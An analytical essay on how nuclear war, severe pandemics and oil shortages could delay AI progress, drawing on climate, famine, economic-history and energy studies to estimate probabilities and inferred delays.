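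In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a nuclear exchange such as one between India and Pakistan would not permanently limit humanity's potential, but that an all-out war might bring down civilisation even if many people survived the bombs. Whether this distinction holds depends on how the smoke from burning cities would affect the climate.

### Would the smoke cause a nuclear winter?

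Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but no rain falls in the stratosphere. There, sunlight heats the particles and lifts them higher, so they can shade the ground for years. Scientists on both sides of the debate accept this, but they disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, the meteorologist G. D. Hess (2020) compared simulations by the two main research groups. Both groups used the same climate model and assumed that India and Pakistan would each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. Michael Mills, Alan Robock and their colleagues assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach heights of about 9 to 13.5 km. In their simulation, most of the soot entered the stratosphere within a couple of weeks, average surface temperatures fell to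 their lowest in a thousand years, and growing seasons shortened by up to 40 days.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 km. Any significant effect on global temperature ended within five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

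Robock's group objected that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had modelled a suburb of Atlanta with too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air. A firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Reisner's model averaged about 0.9, while Robock's colleagues estimated 12.6 to 94.5 for the main Indian and Pakistani targets. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, although Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours, and it left out the storm clouds that form over large fires and can carry smoke upwards.

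Reisner's team then tried 72 grams of fuel. Soot rose only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They said their original method had also overstated soot by a factor of 10 to 100, because it assumed all the carbon in the fuel became soot. Together, these figures imply about 0.2 to 2 million tonnes of soot, even with plenty of fuel. They also argued that concrete buildings burn poorly and collapse into rubble that smothers fires, and that storm clouds might rain out more soot than they lift.

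In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depended heavily on how much fuel burned. Fires burning 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre would have no effect on average global climate. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot would reach the stratosphere and cool the surface. It would reduce sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

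In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Andrew Ross (2025) points out that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a nuclear first strike credible, and that severe cooling would undermine this strategy. This is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it is not evidence of how well a concrete city burns. Wildfire smoke can reach the stratosphere, but the large Canadian and Australian fires of 2017 to 2020 put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, less than 0.5% of what Mills and Robock assumed.

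A 2026 study from the University of Exeter modelled the same 100-bomb war on the border between Russia and Ukraine. Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* that the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The disruption lasted about six years. But according to Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*, the researchers took the figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from the India-Pakistan studies without working out how much fuel eastern European cities contain, so the study doesn't establish that such a war would produce that much soot.

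### What the official reviews found

At Congress's request, a US National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee described wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation, but it did no modelling of its own and did not predict an outcome for any of them. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to their effects on society, and is greatest for the fires and for human behaviour. It recommended that research groups run the same cases through different models. Ross notes that the committee largely avoided judging which existing studies were more credible.

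The committee also thought that countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, so the worst forecasts look too pessimistic. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, 4,400 weapons, more than all the warheads now deployed, hit urban targets and produce 150 million tonnes of soot. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, or about 34 million if only half of them hit cities. These estimates are rough because warheads and cities differ in size.

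A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

### How many people would starve?

Xia and colleagues used a climate model to calculate how six amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed the results into models of ocean fishing and four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), and assumed that yields of other crops would fall as much as yields of those four. In their scenario, stored food runs out in the first year and international trade in food stops. Each country then gives as many of its people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get no food.

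| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, with bigger bombs in the later rows. Calories from crops fall by 7% in the mildest case, by up to half with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the worst case, with 150 million tonnes. That much soot also cools farmland by nearly 15°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age.

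The figures for the smaller wars depend heavily on the assumption that food trade stops. In the same model, stopping food trade in 2010 would have left about 350 million people without enough to eat even with normal harvests. The figure of 255 million is lower only because it counts half of the grain now fed to animals as food for people. The famine in the 5-million-tonne case would therefore result mostly from a failure of trade, which governments could prevent.

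For the largest war, trade matters less because food is too scarce everywhere. The calculation also leaves out factors that would make matters worse, such as fuel and fertiliser shortages, and factors that would help, such as hardier crops. Damage to the ozone layer would add deaths, but far fewer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia after a regional war.

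Brian Toon, who helped develop the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, says that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. CISAC's summary of his lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), adds that these deaths are much harder to predict.

### Famine without a war

Sulphur from a large volcanic eruption can also block sunlight, but the haze it forms usually clears within two or three years, sooner than soot does in most nuclear winter models. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed in Europe and North America during the "year without a summer", and farmers in New England sold animals they could not feed. The cooling was milder than in any of the six nuclear cases. Eruptions of that size have happened about twice in the past thousand years, while much larger ones occur tens of thousands of years apart.

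Several major farming regions could also lose their harvests in the same year to heat, drought or crop disease. The 7% fall in the mildest nuclear case would exceed any drop since world records began in 1961. Even so, the world has some spare food. In 2010 it had about 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, and households wasted roughly a fifth of that. If everyone shared the rest equally, the supply could fall by about 16% before anyone dropped below 1,911 kilocalories a day, or by 33% if nobody wasted anything. People could also eat much of the grain now fed to animals. Most deaths in a single bad year would therefore come from high prices and export bans.

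Even a severe famine might not delay AI by much. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, but computing work continued elsewhere. A famine today would kill mostly people in poor countries, while laboratories in rich countries could outbid other buyers for food. A Tambora-sized eruption or a year of failed harvests would probably delay AI research by a year or less, unless it started a war.

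### Could emergency foods prevent the deaths?

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies foods that people could produce with little sunlight. Seaweed grows quickly in dim light, and bacteria can turn natural gas into protein. Converted paper mills could make sugar from wood fibre. Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator and build simple greenhouses there.

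Researchers working with ALLFED combined such foods into diets in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* and found no life-threatening deficiencies, even for the people most at risk, provided that production grew quickly and everyone could get the food. Some ideas are at a much earlier stage. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* screened a concentrate made from red maple leaves for poisons, which is necessary before anyone eats it.

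Designing an adequate diet from these foods does not show how many lives they would save, but figures from Xia and colleagues give some idea of what adaptation could do. After the largest war, which would produce 150 million tonnes of soot, eating everything that households now waste would save about 260 million of the 5.3 billion people who would otherwise starve. After smaller wars, with up to 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if the world ate all its animal feed, wasted nothing and divided food equally. Without those measures, 2.5 billion people would starve in the 47-million-tonne case. With 150 million tonnes, emergency foods would have to supply about two-thirds of a minimal diet worldwide, within a year or two of a war that had wrecked many of the factories needed to make them.

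Some countries could feed themselves more easily. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops would supply 74% of its people's dietary energy without a nuclear winter, and 29% in a severe one. But even in a severe nuclear winter, the country could grow enough wheat and carrots for a reduced diet on 38% of its present cropland, if it planted them in time and had enough seed and fuel.

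### How likely is a nuclear war each year?

According to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, two quantitative models put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. There are several ways to estimate this chance, but they are all weak.

One way to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war is to count the years without one. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, and 77 years have passed since then without a nuclear war. Muehlhauser and Salamon's coin-toss model, applied to war instead of AI, then gives a chance of 1 in 79, or about 1.3%, for next year. If the true risk were 4% a year, the world would have had only a 4% chance of lasting this long, so higher values look unlikely. A risk as low as 0.01% a year would fit the record very well. The record may also make the risk look lower than it is, because a full nuclear war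 would have left fewer people alive to observe it.

Another method multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to war. Suppose a crisis as grave as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis happens once every 50 years, one in ten such crises leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and half of those grow into a full war. The yearly risk is then 0.1%. If half of such crises led to nuclear use, it would be 0.5%. Analysts apply the same method to false alarms. They have some data on crises and alarms, but almost none on the last step.

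In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters judged the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 to be 4%, or about 1 in 1,900 a year. A yearly risk of 1% would come to 54% over the same period. The two figures measure different events, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. Even 360 million deaths from bombs would be less than half of that, so a full-scale war would count only if famine or disorder killed many more people.

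Fear of war has risen recently. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reports a United Nations survey of 1,300 people from governments, universities and other organisations, in which 36% thought the effects of a large-scale war could reach a significant share of humanity within a year. The question also covered conventional wars, so the result can't be used as a probability of nuclear war. A yearly risk of full nuclear war between 0.1% and 1% seems reasonable, although the true figure could lie outside that range.

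### From damage to delay

The models of nuclear war estimate deaths and food supplies, but not how long AI would be delayed. The delay estimates below are therefore inferences that rest on further assumptions.

A regional war between India and Pakistan would not hit the leading AI laboratories or the most advanced chip plants. If the war sent 5 million tonnes of soot or less into the atmosphere, the United States could still feed itself. East Asia would be more vulnerable, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import most of their grain. They could afford high prices, but they could not buy grain if exporters refused to sell it. If panic, export bans and a financial crash stopped the growth of computing power for two years, while algorithms improved at half their usual pace, AI progress would be delayed by about 1.4 years. The loss of Indian engineers would add a little to that delay.

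A regional war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot would cut food production in the United States and China by about 80%, even if no bombs landed there. Their laboratories would still be standing, but with famine all around them, the setback to progress could be closer to that of a full nuclear war than to that of a smaller regional one.

In a full nuclear war with mild cooling, the United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, would both be targets. London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would be one too. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, close to the Pentagon. Data centres in places such as Malaysia, Brazil, the Gulf states and Australia might survive, along with copies of existing AI models. Taiwan and South Korea might escape the bombs, but their chip plants would lose American software, Japanese chemicals and perhaps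 Dutch machines.

West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within roughly a decade of 1945, with American help that would not be available this time. Suppose survivors needed ten years to restore power and basic industry, and another ten to twenty to rebuild the chip supply chain. If nine-tenths of computing power had been lost and the remainder then doubled every year, making up the loss would take three more years, for a total of 23 to 33. These figures are guesses, and a delay of ten or fifty years would not be surprising.

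If a full nuclear war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and caused severe cooling, the United States, China, Britain and France would each lose more than nine-tenths of their food. Australia and New Zealand would do best, although refugees might arrive in large numbers. The two countries have about 32 million people and good universities, but they make no advanced chips. At the world average of one researcher for every 900 people, they would have about 36,000 researchers, while the world has nine million today. Rich countries have more researchers per person than that, but Australia and New Zealand would still have to do nearly all the world's research with a tiny fraction of today's scientists, many of whom would be needed to keep people fed. This would be a collapse, and progress would be delayed for as long as recovery took.

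| Case | Deaths | Probable delay (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Regional war, up to 5 million tonnes of soot | 27 million from bombs, up to 255 million from hunger | One to three years |
| Full war, mild cooling | About 360 million from bombs, more from lost trade and power | Two to four decades |
| Full war, severe cooling | More than 5 billion | The recovery time, perhaps a century or more |

A war might even prevent a singularity. One commenter on a fundraising post by the Singularity Institute (2011), a research group concerned with AI risk, worried that nuclear war could leave civilisation too damaged ever to reach a good singularity, and put the chance at 0.1% to 1%. A second commenter asked whether this was the overall chance or the chance if a war happened, since the two would be very different. He or she also suspected that a war would lower the risk of extinction, because people would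 have more time to think about the dangers while they rebuilt.

The expected date of a singularity depends as much on the likelihood of war as on the damage. If a singularity is ten years away, a yearly risk of 1% gives a 10% chance that a full war comes first, and a thirty-year setback would push the expected date back by about three years. A yearly risk of 0.1% would push it back by less than four months. If a singularity is a century away, the chance that a full war comes first is 63% at a yearly risk of 1% and 10% at 0.1%.

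## How far would a pandemic set progress back?

A pandemic kills people but, unlike nuclear war, doesn't destroy cities. Chip factories, data centres and records would remain intact, so the survivors could in principle go back to work as soon as it ended. The delay to AI would depend mainly on whether enough people kept power, food and transport running, and whether anyone who knew how to operate the most specialised machines survived.

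### The Black Death

Plague killed about 40% of Europeans within five years of reaching Sicily in 1347. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) describes it as a comparatively pure population shock, because land, buildings and livestock survived.

At first, crops went unharvested and builders stopped work. In England, output per person fell by 6% in a year, and real wages fell by about 20% over two years. Since roughly 55% of the English died, the country's total output must have fallen by more than half.

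Wages then rose for decades, because each surviving worker had more land and tools. But a smaller population also meant smaller markets, less trade and less specialisation, which pushed incomes down. The net effect varied by country. Incomes rose strongly in northern Italy and more modestly in England, but fell in Spain, which already had plenty of land and few people. A modern economy depends much less on land and much more on specialisation, so Spain may be the better guide to what would happen today.

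Egypt is a more worrying precedent. European farmers relied on rain and could abandon their worst fields, but Egyptian farmers relied on irrigation works that needed about the same upkeep however many people were left. The works decayed, fields flooded, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Power grids and chip factories are similar because they need a minimum number of skilled staff even if half their customers have died.

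Europe kept its technology after the Black Death. Jedwab and colleagues report that book production per person rose, even before printing, and that the number of universities grew. But medieval skills were fairly easy to preserve because many towns had their own blacksmiths and weavers. Modern skills are often confined to a few people. Suppose a chip factory needs a thousand separate skills and five people have each one. If 40% of people die at random, the chance that all five holders of a given skill die is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the factory would lose about ten skills. If 2% die, it would almost certainly lose none.

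### The 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1% of humanity. The same share today would be about 170 million. *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2022) estimates from data on 48 countries that the pandemic cut output by 6% in a typical country.

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about half a per cent of the United States population in its worst year, many of them of working age. Velde (2020), in *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, found that industrial production fell by 20% between July 1918 and January 1919 but recovered almost immediately. Business failures declined throughout, and employment figures suggest that the end of the First World War caused most of the recession. The recession that began in 1920, after the main waves of influenza had passed,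 cut industrial production by half.

Other economists have found lasting damage in the American areas with the most deaths. According to an article on VoxEU, however, such comparisons don't show how little the pandemic affected the national economy. Both findings could be correct, because a badly hit city can lose business to its neighbours without changing the national total much.

The 1918 flu pandemic barely interrupted inventors. In *Lockdowns and Innovation*, Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues (2020) counted patents by month of application in 50 large American cities. Applications had been falling since early 1917, probably because of the war, and began to rise again around October 1918, when the pandemic was near its deadliest. Inventors in cities that kept restrictions for longer went on to file 7% to 12% more patents than those in other cities. Some of these applications must have been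 for work done earlier, but a serious loss of research should have shown up within a year or two.

### Covid-19

Covid killed perhaps 0.3% of humanity, a much smaller share than the 1918 influenza did. Yet world output fell by about 3% in 2020, when economists had expected it to grow by about 3%. That shortfall was close to the 6% estimated for 1918. Most of the loss came from lockdowns and people's efforts to avoid infection, not from deaths. Output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021.

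The chip shortage that followed resulted mostly from high demand. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in spring 2020, just as people working from home began buying more computers. When car sales recovered, the foundries had already promised their capacity to other customers, and in 2021 carmakers built roughly ten million fewer vehicles than planned. Outbreaks in Malaysia, where many companies package and test chips, worsened the shortage. Even so, world chip sales rose by about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021. Taiwan kept the virus almost entirely out in 2020, recording seven deaths, and TSMC's revenue grew by a quarter.

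Scientific research suffered more than chip production. In surveys from April 2020, American and European scientists reported that their working week had shrunk from about 61 hours to 54. Those who needed laboratories lost the most time. The number of published papers still rose that year, partly because scientists wrote up work they had already done. But scientists who weren't studying Covid started about a third fewer new projects, which could have slowed their fields for several years.

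AI researchers were luckier, because they could access their computers from home. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose by 40% in 2020 and then fell slightly in 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting protein shapes that November. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using more than sixty times as much computation as for GPT-3, by outside estimates. Progress might have been slightly faster without the pandemic, but there is no sign here of a delay of more than a few months.

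### When absence becomes collapse

Covid was a mild test of basic services. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* (Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues) found that illness kept few American essential workers at home overall in March and April 2020, though absence was higher in some jobs. A disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola would be a much harsher test, because healthy people would stay away from work too. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, largely because people feared infection, although few of them caught the disease.

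*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) describes how failures could spread from one service to another. If the power fails, water pumps and telephone networks soon fail too. People without water cannot wash or stay at home, so more of them catch the disease and fewer come to work to repair the power supply.

Services probably don't all fail at the same level of absence, because much depends on who is missing. America's farms were short of only about 2% of their workers during Covid, but meat processing fell by up to 40%, since its staff work close together indoors. In a power company's control room, one infection can put a whole shift into quarantine, and a company without a plan could run out of operators within weeks. Nuclear power stations refuel every 18 to 24 months, and hundreds of specialists have to work side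 by side to do it.

A simple calculation shows why failure could come quite suddenly. Suppose each of five services has twelve qualified operators and needs at least eight of them on a given day. If absences are independent, the chances are:

| Share of operators absent | A given service has enough staff | All five have enough staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 20% | 93% | 69% |
| 30% | 72% | 20% |
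| 40% | 44% | 2% |

The staffing numbers are invented. Real managers would ask people to work longer hours or bring back retired staff, but colleagues also infect one another, so absences would come in clusters. Even so, doubling the absence rate can do far more than double the damage.

Society could manage for a while with far fewer workers than usual if the right ones turned up. American governments classed about 55 million people as essential during Covid. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that society would need between 14 million and 45 million of them to keep functioning in an extreme pandemic. The lower figure assumes that shops and restaurants close, others deliver food, and hospitals postpone non-urgent care.

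### Masks, islands and stockpiles

Protecting those workers would require better equipment than disposable masks, such as reusable rubber respirators or hoods with a powered air filter. Mulhall and colleagues' central estimate is that American workers would need 33 million of these in the first three months. Hospitals, the armed forces and the national stockpile hold about 1.5 million. With those in shops, warehouses and private companies, the total is 7.1 million, about a fifth of the need.

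The national stockpile of about 440,000 could by itself protect everyone needed to manufacture more, which would take about 270,000. The gap might therefore close with time, but an unprotected power company could fail before then. Vaccines would take longer. Mail.ru's *Эксперты ВОЗ заявили об угрозе нового вирусного удара по миру* (2026) reports a warning from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board that preparations are lagging behind the risk, and that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach poor countries after the outbreak began.

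Employers can also isolate their workers from everyone else. In spring 2020 the operator of New York State's power grid housed 37 control-room staff on site. An island can isolate its whole population if it acts early. In 1918 American Samoa kept ships' passengers out and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Isolation would protect knowledge better than it would protect production. Taiwan could again close its borders to travellers, but its chip factories would still need chemicals and spare parts from countries where people were dying. Stocks would keep the factories running for some months. Food stocks would also help for a while, though farming could suffer for longer. Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates that yields of major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year without industrial supplies, not counting the effect of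 losing farm workers.

### How likely is a pandemic that bad?

Natural pandemics on the scale of Covid are fairly common. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, estimate a 2% to 3% chance each year of one that kills at least as many people as Covid did. They simulated how diseases jump from animals to people and then spread, because the historical record contains too few large pandemics. The record is consistent with their estimate, since it includes two very large pandemics in about a century, the 1918 influenza and Covid. The four or more influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks that *Global health 2050* counts between them were all much less deadly than Covid.

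*Pandemic risk* cites an insurance-industry model that estimates the annual probability of an influenza pandemic as bad as that of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%. These figures exclude laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

Estimates for human-caused outbreaks rest almost entirely on expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain laboratory skills. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model to estimate a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker without help from AI. But an epidemic of 100,000 deaths would be far smaller than Covid, so these estimates are of little use for assessing collapse.

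The 2022 forecasting tournament covered much larger disasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Specialists in biological risk gave 3%. Spread evenly over the period, those are yearly risks of about 1 in 9,700 and 1 in 2,600.

The two groups disagreed even more about how likely such a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, which implies that one in 80 of these catastrophes would cause extinction. The specialists put it at 1%, which implies one in three. The specialists know more about pathogens, but nobody has seen an engineered pandemic, so neither group had past cases to learn from. For natural pathogens, both groups put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or less.

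### From deaths to delay

None of these studies estimates a delay to AI, so the ranges below are inferences. They use the earlier estimate that each year without growth in computing power delays AI progress by about 0.7 years, if algorithms improve at half their usual pace.

| Case | What happens | Probable delay (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Up to 2% of people die, as in 1918, and growth in computing power stops for a year at most | None to eight months |
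| Severe | About a tenth die, basic services hold, and growth in computing power stops for two to five years | One and a half to three and a half years |
| Extreme, services hold | About 40% die, as in the Black Death | One to two decades |
| Extreme, services fail | Industry and government collapse | The recovery time, perhaps a century or more |

The third row is the least certain. If research slowed in proportion to the number of researchers, losing 40% of them would stretch ten years of work to about seventeen. Survivors would also have to relearn lost skills and restart the chip industry, which might add anything from a few years to more than a decade.

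The delay would be shorter if AI were already doing much of the research, because the disease would not affect computers directly. A shortage of workers would also make automation more valuable. After the Black Death, many English landowners switched from growing grain to keeping sheep, which needed fewer workers. Employers might turn to AI and robots for the same reason. But data centres would still need people to supply and repair them, and even a highly automated laboratory would stop if the power failed.

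The average date of a singularity depends more on whether services keep running than on the exact number of deaths. If a singularity is ten years away, the specialists' figure implies about a 0.4% chance that an engineered catastrophe happens first. Weighted by that chance, a three-year delay would push the average date back by about four days, and a collapse with a 300-year recovery would push it back by about fourteen months.

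## Could running short of oil halt progress?

A civilisation could also decline slowly, without a war or a plague, if it used up the fuel it depends on. Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall permanently. Between about 2005 and 2010, many people feared it had arrived. Some expected the fall in production to end technological progress and any chance of a singularity.

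### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, argued in 1956 that oil production in any region rises, peaks and falls along a roughly bell-shaped curve, because companies find the big, easy fields first. A common formula for the curve is

P = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

P is annual production, Q is all the oil produced so far, U is all the oil that will ever be produced, and r is the initial growth rate. Production peaks when Q reaches half of U.

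Hubbert calculated that American oil production would peak by about 1970 if the country had 200 billion barrels in total. It did peak in 1970, which made him famous. His world forecast, in the same paper, was much less accurate. He expected a peak around 2000 at roughly 34 million barrels a day, but by then the world was using more than twice that and production was still growing.

The formula's weak point is the estimate of U. Production grows at a rate of r × (1 − 2Q/U), so if companies have extracted 5% of the oil, it grows at 90% of r. If there is really twice as much oil, they have extracted only 2.5%, and production grows at 95% of r. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from early production figures. U also changes, because higher prices and better drilling make more oil worth extracting.

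By 2005, production of conventional crude, the kind that flows easily from ordinary wells, had almost stopped growing. In July 2008 the price reached $147 a barrel, about $220 in today's money.

### How an oil shortage could stop research

In *Our faith in technology*, written around 2008, the physicist Richard Jones explains why energy matters to technology. Britain used about 20 gigajoules of energy per person in 1800 and 175 two centuries later, the latter equivalent to more than four tonnes of oil. Making ten tonnes of steel takes more than eight tonnes of oil or its equivalent, while growing ten tonnes of wheat takes about a third of a tonne, much of it for fertiliser. If oil becomes scarce, transport, food and machinery all cost more, which leaves less money for research and new factories.

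Jones also denied that technology has any momentum of its own. Moore's law holds because thousands of companies and laboratories plan around it, so it is closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy than a law of nature. Technology "need not advance at all", he wrote, and a social collapse caused by a shortage of resources would end Moore's law abruptly. This is a good reply to anyone who extends Kurzweil's curves without asking what sustains them, but it does not show that a shortage of oil would cause a collapse.

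The most technical argument for a collapse concerns energy return on investment, the energy a source delivers divided by the energy needed to obtain it. At a ratio of 50, society uses 2% of the energy to get more. At 10 it uses 10%, at 5 it uses 20%, and at 2 it uses half. A falling ratio therefore does little harm until it gets low.

Replacing oil takes energy, and most of it is needed before the new plants produce anything. Pessimists call this the energy trap. Suppose oil supplies a third of the world's energy and declines by 3% a year, so that each year's new plants have to replace 1% of the world's energy. If the plants last 30 years and return ten times the energy put into them, building them takes 3% of the world's energy every year. If they return five times as much, it takes 6%. Either would be a heavy burden in a country already short of fuel. But many estimates of the energy return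 for modern solar panels are ten times or higher, and economies have survived bigger losses.

### Why economies can adapt

In 2010 a blogger on energy and economics ranked peak oil, climate change and the singularity as successively larger and later threats. The blogger argued that rich societies waste so much oil that they can cut their use by a few per cent a year for decades. People can share cars, buy smaller ones or ride electric bicycles, and high prices are an immediate signal to do so, which climate change lacks. The blogger thought the main danger of peak oil was that countries would fight over the remaining oil.

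History gives the claim about adaptation some support. World oil use fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983, after the Iranian Revolution raised prices, yet the world economy still grew slightly. A commenter on Jones's essay likewise thought that nuclear power, renewables and biofuels would make an oil shortage manageable, though perhaps with difficulty.

Scarce oil might even encourage automation, because a security guard who drives to work in a pickup uses far more oil than a robot that runs on electricity.

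Poor and isolated countries cope much less well with losing oil. After the Soviet Union fell, Cuba lost over half its oil imports and its economy shrank by about a third in four years. North Korea also lost its cheap Soviet oil, and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. Both countries lost other trade and credit at the same time, so oil was only part of the cause. Both governments survived, but neither country was in a position to do advanced research.

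### What happened instead

World oil production did not go into permanent decline. American companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and cracking the rock with high-pressure water. American crude production had halved since its 1970 peak, but by the mid-2020s it was well above that peak. The world produced about 106 million barrels a day in 2025, according to figures in WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). That was about 20 million more than in 2008.

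Alternatives also became much cheaper. Jones had written that solar power was too expensive to replace fossil fuels and hoped nanotechnology would change that. Between 2010 and the mid-2020s, the costs of solar electricity and lithium-ion batteries each fell by roughly 90%, mostly through mass production and steady engineering.

The shale boom may not last. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, thinks American shale production probably peaked in 2025 at just over 9 million barrels a day, as Zawya's *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026) reports. But most of the debate about a peak now concerns demand. OPEC expects demand to reach 124 million barrels a day by 2050. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, expects just over 101 million in 2035 under governments' stated policies. If governments speed up the switch to electricity,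 the IEA expects 97 million in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026).

OPEC's members depend on oil sales, which is a reason to discount its forecast, but long-range demand forecasts deserve little trust whoever makes them. In October 2026 OPEC still expected demand to rise slightly that year, to 105.7 million barrels a day, according to Enerdata's *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026* (2026). A month later the IEA forecast a fall to 102.3 million for the same year. If the IEA is right about the longer term, production will peak because people want less oil, and that kind of peak wouldn't hold back research.

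### The oil shock of 2026

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in late February 2026 severely tested these arguments. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. From March to September, world production averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). That is a fall of about 7.5%. The IEA put the Gulf's total losses at 2.8 billion barrels by November, or about 26 days of world production.

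Oil prices rose from about $60 a barrel at the start of the year to a peak of $144 in April. They climbed back to $136 in early October, then fell to around $93 in November, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). Diesel in Europe still cost 77% more than before the war.

Some traders had expected $200 oil, and the International Monetary Fund had warned of a possible global recession. Yet six months into the war the Fund still expected the world economy to grow by 3% in 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Crude Calculations* (2026). The war happened to start when the IEA was expecting a surplus of nearly 4 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent oil through pipelines that avoid the strait, and importers cut their consumption. Governments also agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency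 stocks, equal to only about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why the Iran War Hasn’t Caused a Global Oil Crisis — Yet* (2026).

Emergency stocks would not help for long against a permanent decline. But a decline of 3% a year would take about two and a half years to remove as much oil as the war removed almost at once, giving people time to buy different cars and build power stations. The shock is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse from peak oil, but weaker evidence about the effects of decades of shortage.

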